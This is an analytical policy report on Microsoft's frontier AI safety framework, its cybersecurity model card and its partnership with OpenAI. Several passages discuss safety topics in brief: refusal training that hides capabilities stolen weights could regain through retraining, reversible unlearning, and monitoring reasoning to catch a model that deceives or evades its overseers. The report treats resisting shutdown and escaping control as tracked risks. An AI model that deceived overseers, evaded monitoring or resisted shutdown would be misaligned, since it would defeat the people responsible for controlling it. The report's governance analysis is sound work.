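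The score also partly reflects the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles 90% of the work and passes the hardest cases to GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*. Customers get the abilities of the whole system, but the framework rates one model at a time and seems to leave out OpenAI's. An assessor who looked only at MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could correctly give it a low rating that understates what the product can do.

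The model's own scores are mixed. If 0.314 is a success rate, the model exploited the flaws in nearly a third of the CVEBench tasks. Microsoft's medium level for offensive cyberoperations covers help with planning simple deception but not with carrying it out, so a model that breaks into web applications seems to belong at medium or higher. The zeros on ExploitGym count against a high rating because they suggest the model can't write the harder exploits a destructive attack might need.

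But a zero can mean that a model can't do something or that it refuses to. Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the finished model, after safety training that taught it to refuse offensive tasks. Under the framework, testers are supposed to find out what a model could do if an attacker stopped it from refusing, for example with further training. Microsoft's experts may have done this in their part of the assessment. Without their results, a reader can't tell whether someone who stole the weights would get a model that can't write browser exploits or one that could after a few days of retraining.

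Microsoft offered MAI-Cyber-1-Flash only to MDASH customers it had reviewed and approved, and only for defensive work. It also set the safeguards to refuse ambiguous requests, accepting that this would sometimes block legitimate users. These restrictions are sensible for a tool that finds security holes, and they would probably stop most casual misuse.

Microsoft also trained the model to forget material that could help with weapons, violence or harm to children. If this worked, it is better than refusal, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. But researchers have often restored supposedly forgotten knowledge with a little retraining, and the card doesn't report how well the forgetting held up.

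### A model that general tests would miss

The framework's first screening could overlook a specialized model such as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Microsoft designed it to find security flaws, which is one of the main skills in offensive cyberoperations. But it is probably a weaker general reasoner than MAI-Thinking-1, which didn't lead the field, so it is unlikely to show frontier-level ability in mathematics or in reasoning over long texts.

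The legal thresholds would not cover it either. Training a model with 5 billion active parameters on as much text as MAI-Thinking-1 would take about 10^24 FLOPs, a tenth of the EU threshold. Reaching that threshold would take more than 330 trillion tokens.

Microsoft tested this model well anyway, possibly because its Responsible AI program has stricter rules for systems with significant cyber capabilities. Even without the framework, the company evidently recognizes that a cybersecurity model might be dangerous. A specialist model for designing proteins might also get careful attention, but mistakes are more likely when the danger is a side effect of the model's purpose.

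Because Microsoft worked outside the framework, it was not required to take the final steps of placing the model on the four-level scale, arguing that the remaining risk was low or medium, and publishing the classification. It may have done the first two privately.

Microsoft does use one of the framework's terms in the card, where it calls its first set of benchmarks "leading indicators of cyber capability". In the framework, leading indicators are general skills such as planning and mathematics, but in the card they include writing malware. Microsoft has said it intends to move its first screening towards direct tests of this kind. The card may be part of that change, or the red team may simply have used a familiar phrase.

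The two models' published evidence can be compared with the five capabilities on the 2026 list.

| Tracked capability | MAI-Thinking-1: safety chapters and benchmarks | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash: model card |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Refusal tests, with uplift tests out of scope | Training to forget weapons content, without results |
| Offensive cyberoperations | Refusal tests and red teaming for misuse | Direct tests, with some scores |
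| Advanced autonomy | Programming benchmarks | Expert tests, without results |
| Loss of control | No dedicated test | No dedicated test |
| Harmful manipulation | Refusal tests on elections and politics | No dedicated test |
| Rating from low to critical | None | None |

The gaps for the last two capabilities are unsurprising because Microsoft hadn't published thresholds for them. The election tests, like the fraud tests on GPT-5, measure willingness rather than persuasive skill.

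### Later models and government testing

Microsoft has kept releasing models quickly. It updated its small programming model on 11 August 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists 138 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active. On 17 November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced seven more models.

Of these, MAI Cyber 2 Flash matters most for the framework. Microsoft built it within four months of releasing its first cyber model. Microsoft AI says it outperforms GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task.

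One benchmark isn't enough to show that MAI Cyber 2 Flash would also deserve a critical rating. A specialized model can beat a stronger general model on the task it was trained for and do much worse on everything else an attacker needs to do, such as moving through a network unnoticed. For example, the earlier model scored 96% on CyberGym and zero on ExploitGym, although the CyberGym score was for the whole system rather than the model alone.

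Still, the claim is a strong reason to run the full assessment. Unlike GPT-6 Astra, MAI Cyber 2 Flash is Microsoft's own model, so the company can't leave the assessment to OpenAI. The low cost is another reason, because an attacker could make more than fifty attempts for the price of one with GPT-6 Astra. No rating for the model under the framework appears to be public as of early December 2026.

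The programming models raise a similar question about scope. Microsoft says that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. A model slightly behind a leading competitor wouldn't have had frontier capabilities under the 2025 definition. Under the 2026 version, whether it does depends on how much computation was used to train it. A company that competes on price has good reason to keep its models small, so Microsoft could keep releasing very capable models that never reach the legal thresholds.

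Governments could supply some of the missing evidence. Microsoft made testing agreements in 2026 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, but it doesn't name either body in its accounts of the outside testing of MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The UK institute has already tested GPT-6 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. If it did the same with MAI Cyber 2 Flash and published the result, outsiders could see whether Microsoft's model matches GPT-6 Astra in a simulated attack as well as on a benchmark.

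## Did relying on OpenAI's models narrow the risks Microsoft took responsibility for?

Relying on OpenAI clearly affects which models Microsoft is responsible for under its framework, but there is much less evidence that it affected which risks Microsoft listed. Companies that don't depend on another developer's models have chosen nearly the same three risks as Microsoft did in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice explains the two risks Microsoft added in 2026 at least as well as the company's new freedom to build large models does.

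### What Microsoft was allowed to build

Microsoft chose early to depend on OpenAI. In 2019 it invested $1 billion in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had argued for building AI in-house instead.

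The partnership came to limit what Microsoft could build itself. Microsoft had agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* cites a mid-2025 Wall Street Journal report that the ban ran until 2030.

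Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. They describe the cap as a computing threshold but don't give the figure. In the 2025 version of the framework, Microsoft promised to screen any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs. If the cap was lower, this promise could not have applied to any model Microsoft trained while the cap was in force.

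Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2025) said it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Any models it built for this purpose using OpenAI's intellectual property would face computing limits until OpenAI declared AGI, but those limits were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI remained Microsoft's "frontier model partner".

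Nine days later, Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. He told Fortune that Microsoft was "free to pursue our own superintelligence" while still working closely with OpenAI. He expected the team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

On 27 April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2026) said its licence to OpenAI's models would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The companies also removed the contract's AGI clause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the computing limits, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

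| Date | Event | Latest edition of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Microsoft decides to build its own frontier models, by Suleyman's account | 2025 version, published in February |
| October 2025 | The new agreement lets Microsoft pursue AGI | 2025 version |
| November 2025 | Suleyman announces the superintelligence team | 2025 version |
| February 2026 | The companies confirm that the October terms still apply | 2026 version, published the same month |
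| April 2026 | The licence becomes non-exclusive | 2026 version |
| June 2026 | Microsoft releases MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 version |

The first row comes from a June 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. Suleyman said Microsoft had "sort of made the decision" to become a frontier developer "in the early part of last year" and that this decision informed the contract negotiations. Microsoft therefore published the first edition at about the time it was making that decision, while its contract still prevented it from acting on it.

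The companies don't say in either public announcement who should test a model for dangerous capabilities. They come closest in the October agreement, which extends Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but they don't define those guardrails. The full contracts may contain more detail.

### What each explanation predicts

Microsoft may have kept its list short because it had no frontier model of its own in early 2025 and could leave harder risks to OpenAI. It may instead have adopted a list already common among developers. Or the law may have set the list, at least in 2026.

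| Explanation | Prediction for 2025 | Prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on OpenAI | Microsoft leaves out risks that OpenAI already tracks | Microsoft adds risks once it can build large models |
| A common list | Microsoft's list matches those of other developers | Microsoft's list changes when theirs do |
| Law | None, because the EU Code and the American laws weren't final | Microsoft adds the risks that the new rules name |

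### The 2025 list

Microsoft's omissions are what we would expect if it was relying on OpenAI to handle some risks. In February 2025, OpenAI was still using its December 2023 framework, under which it tracked persuasion and was particularly concerned about models escaping their programmers' control. Those are close to the two capabilities Microsoft left out, so Microsoft could have assumed that OpenAI had them covered.

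Microsoft may also have lacked the knowledge to assess these risks. According to The Decoder, citing a report in The Information, Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, because OpenAI shared information selectively. A company that doesn't know how a model learned to reason would have trouble testing whether the model would deceive its overseers.

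In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and moved self-copying and the undermining of safeguards to its research categories. If Microsoft had left these risks out because OpenAI was tracking them, the change gave it a reason to reconsider. Microsoft had promised to revisit its list frequently, but the published list stayed the same for another ten months. Microsoft may still have been relying on OpenAI's other policies, since OpenAI continued to address persuasion outside its framework.

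Microsoft's decision to track advanced autonomy is harder to reconcile with the explanation that it left the hardest risks to its supplier. In the 2025 version, Microsoft gave a critical rating to any model that could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Such a model would be close to AGI, which Microsoft wasn't allowed to build, so on this explanation advanced autonomy should have been the first risk it left out.

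The overlap with AGI isn't exact, partly because the companies also defined AGI financially. Under a 2023 addition to the contract, OpenAI's board could declare "Sufficient AGI" if its systems were capable of earning the maximum profits owed to investors. The programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the clause's history, puts those profits at about $100 billion. A model could automate AI research without earning nearly that much.

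Microsoft may have lost nothing by promising to track a capability it wasn't allowed to build, but that doesn't fully explain why it made the promise. It also wasn't allowed to build a model powerful enough to escape human control, yet it didn't list loss of control until 2026.

In the 2025 version, Microsoft already listed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning among the methods it used where appropriate. This monitoring would help with loss of control, but it can also catch ordinary misuse, so listing it doesn't prove that Microsoft was preparing for a model that evades its overseers. Oddly, Microsoft removed this example in the 2026 version, which also added loss of control to the list.

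The list of risks that AI companies share explains the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework better than the company's reliance on OpenAI does. METR's comparison shows that Anthropic and OpenAI, which build their own leading models, also cover only weapons, cyberattacks and AI research or autonomy. Neither had a supplier to leave the other risks to, so a company can arrive at a short list without relying on a supplier.

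Reliance on OpenAI could still help explain why Microsoft stopped at the common list. Deciding whether to add a new risk takes specialists and time, and a company with no frontier model has little reason to do more of that work than its competitors. If this explanation is right, the common list determined which risks Microsoft chose, and relying on OpenAI reduced the pressure to look further. This is plausible, but no published document confirms it.

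### The two additions of 2026

The 2026 version added harmful manipulation, which only two of the twelve companies in METR's comparison covered. If Microsoft had been following most of its competitors, it would have left manipulation out again, so the common list doesn't explain this addition.

The law explains Microsoft's longer list of risks much better than its relationship with OpenAI does. Microsoft added exactly the two risks in the EU Code that it wasn't already tracking, and its change log cites the new rules but not the new agreement with OpenAI.

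Microsoft kept advanced autonomy on its list even though it isn't one of the Code's four risks, so the law doesn't explain the whole list. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that future gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that Microsoft was pursuing it. His plans suggest a good reason to keep advanced autonomy on the list, since a company that intends to automate its own research should track whether it has succeeded.

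The additions are also consistent with Microsoft's freedom to build large models. They came four months after the October agreement, and Suleyman discussed similar dangers in between. Goldman and Kahn reported that, on the day he announced his team, he mentioned social manipulation and autonomous systems acting outside human intent as risks that developers should understand.

He was firmer about loss of control in a later interview with Bloomberg, saying Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. These remarks show that the person in charge of building Microsoft's largest models took both risks seriously, but not that he asked for either to go on the list. The EU had also published its Code months before he made them.

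In the 2026 version, Microsoft uses the phrase "first party frontier model development" only in its entries for the two new capabilities, perhaps because it had its new in-house models in mind. Its lawyers could also have added the phrase to make clear that the new commitments didn't extend to OpenAI's models.

The timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The EU published its Code in July 2025, the companies announced their agreement in October, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Microsoft published the new edition in February. Any of the first three events could have prompted a revision that took a few months to write.

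The two causes may also have worked together. If the old cap had kept Microsoft's models below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, the Code's safety duties might never have applied to the company. Once Microsoft could train larger models, it had good reason to prepare for those duties.

If the October agreement had gone ahead but the EU had never written its Code, Microsoft might well have added loss of control to its framework, since Suleyman was publicly worried about it and Google DeepMind already covered misalignment. Microsoft probably wouldn't have added harmful manipulation, because most other frontier developers didn't track it and Microsoft could have left it to the Responsible AI program.

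If the EU had written its Code but Microsoft had remained under the old contract, Microsoft might still have added both capabilities to show regulators that it was cooperating, but it would have been under less pressure to do so. The law therefore seems to better explain why Microsoft added manipulation, while either the law or the new agreement could explain why it added loss of control. Dated internal drafts might settle the matter. For instance, if they showed that Microsoft had proposed both additions before October, the agreement would be a less likely cause.

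### The comparison with Amazon

Amazon is the closest comparison because, like Microsoft, it trains its own models (Nova) and offers another developer's (Anthropic's Claude) to its cloud customers. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025, the same month as Microsoft's first edition. The framework lists three "critical capabilities": CBRN weapons proliferation, offensive cyberoperations and automated AI research and development.

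The first two capabilities Amazon tracks are almost the same as Microsoft's. The third is narrower than Microsoft's advanced autonomy category, since it covers AI research but not other expert work. Amazon also limits its main promise to frontier models "developed by Amazon", which is clearer than Microsoft's reference to its "most advanced AI models". Both companies therefore wrote their frameworks mainly for the models they build, although they also sell models that other companies train.

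The similarity between Microsoft's and Amazon's lists is weak evidence that selling another company's models leads to a short list. If Amazon had been leaving the harder risks to Anthropic, Anthropic's policy should have covered them, but METR's comparison shows that it covers only the same three areas. In early 2025, Microsoft, by contrast, could at least have pointed to OpenAI's work on persuasion.

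Google is another useful case. It offers Claude through its own cloud service, yet it covers both manipulation and misalignment.

| Company | Sells another developer's leading models? | Risks covered beyond the three common areas |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 version | Yes, OpenAI's | None |
| Amazon | Yes, Anthropic's | None |
| Google | Yes, Anthropic's | Manipulation and misalignment |
| Anthropic | No | None |
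| OpenAI, from April 2025 | No | None |

Some companies that sell other developers' models have short lists, and so do some that don't. Five companies are too few to rule out an effect, and Google differs importantly from Microsoft because it runs its main AI products on its own Gemini models. Depending on another company's models might matter more than selling them, but the comparison can't test that because no other company in the table has depended on another developer as heavily as Microsoft.

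Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the EU Code, but as of December 2025, five months after its publication, METR found that none of their published policies listed manipulation as a risk. They may have needed more time, since Microsoft took seven months. The Code also lets signatories give regulators a fuller framework than the one they publish. Still, the Code evidently didn't force every signatory to change its public list at once, so Microsoft's decision to change its own list was partly voluntary.

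### Which models and which risks

Microsoft's double role could have affected which models it assesses and which risks it assesses them for. The documents show an effect on which models it assesses. The 2026 version of the framework appears to leave out OpenAI's models unless Microsoft changes them substantially, and its one-third rule for fine-tuning defines when a change is substantial.

In both editions, Microsoft also writes as a developer, saying it shares information about a model's performance and responsible use with "downstream actors", meaning those who build the model into their own systems. Microsoft is itself the downstream company when it puts an OpenAI model into Copilot, but neither edition states what information it then needs from OpenAI or what it would do if OpenAI refused to provide it.

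The evidence that relying on OpenAI's models affected Microsoft's list of risks is indirect. The most suggestive evidence is that, in both editions of the framework, Microsoft leaves risks that depend heavily on how a model is used to its Responsible AI program, which also covers products that use OpenAI's models.

This division suits a company that mainly deploys someone else's models. Suppose Copilot, running on an OpenAI model, began pressuring lonely users to keep talking to it. Microsoft would discover the problem in its own product, and its reviewers could deal with it by changing instructions, adding filters or removing a feature, without retraining the model or rating how persuasive it was. Staff who usually deal with manipulation this way might reasonably see it as a product risk.

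But a company that trains its own models can reach the same conclusion, as OpenAI did about persuasion in April 2025. The division also can't explain why Microsoft left out loss of control, because a model's ability to resist shutdown has little to do with culture or regional laws, and a product team can't easily fix it with a filter.

In its report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says it defined the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework "in the context of the development and deployment of highly capable AI models". This makes the boundary of its responsibility less clear, because "deployment" could include OpenAI's models or only Microsoft's own.

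No Microsoft employee appears to have said publicly that the partnership influenced the list. Suleyman came closest to discussing the subject when he told the podcast Decoder that Microsoft shouldn't be "just a recipient of somebody else's IP that we then slightly modify". That fairly describes much of Microsoft's position in early 2025, when it promised to assess its most advanced models and relied on OpenAI for the most advanced models in its products. But Suleyman was discussing what Microsoft was free to build and why it needed its own models, and he didn't mention how it had chosen the risks to test them for.
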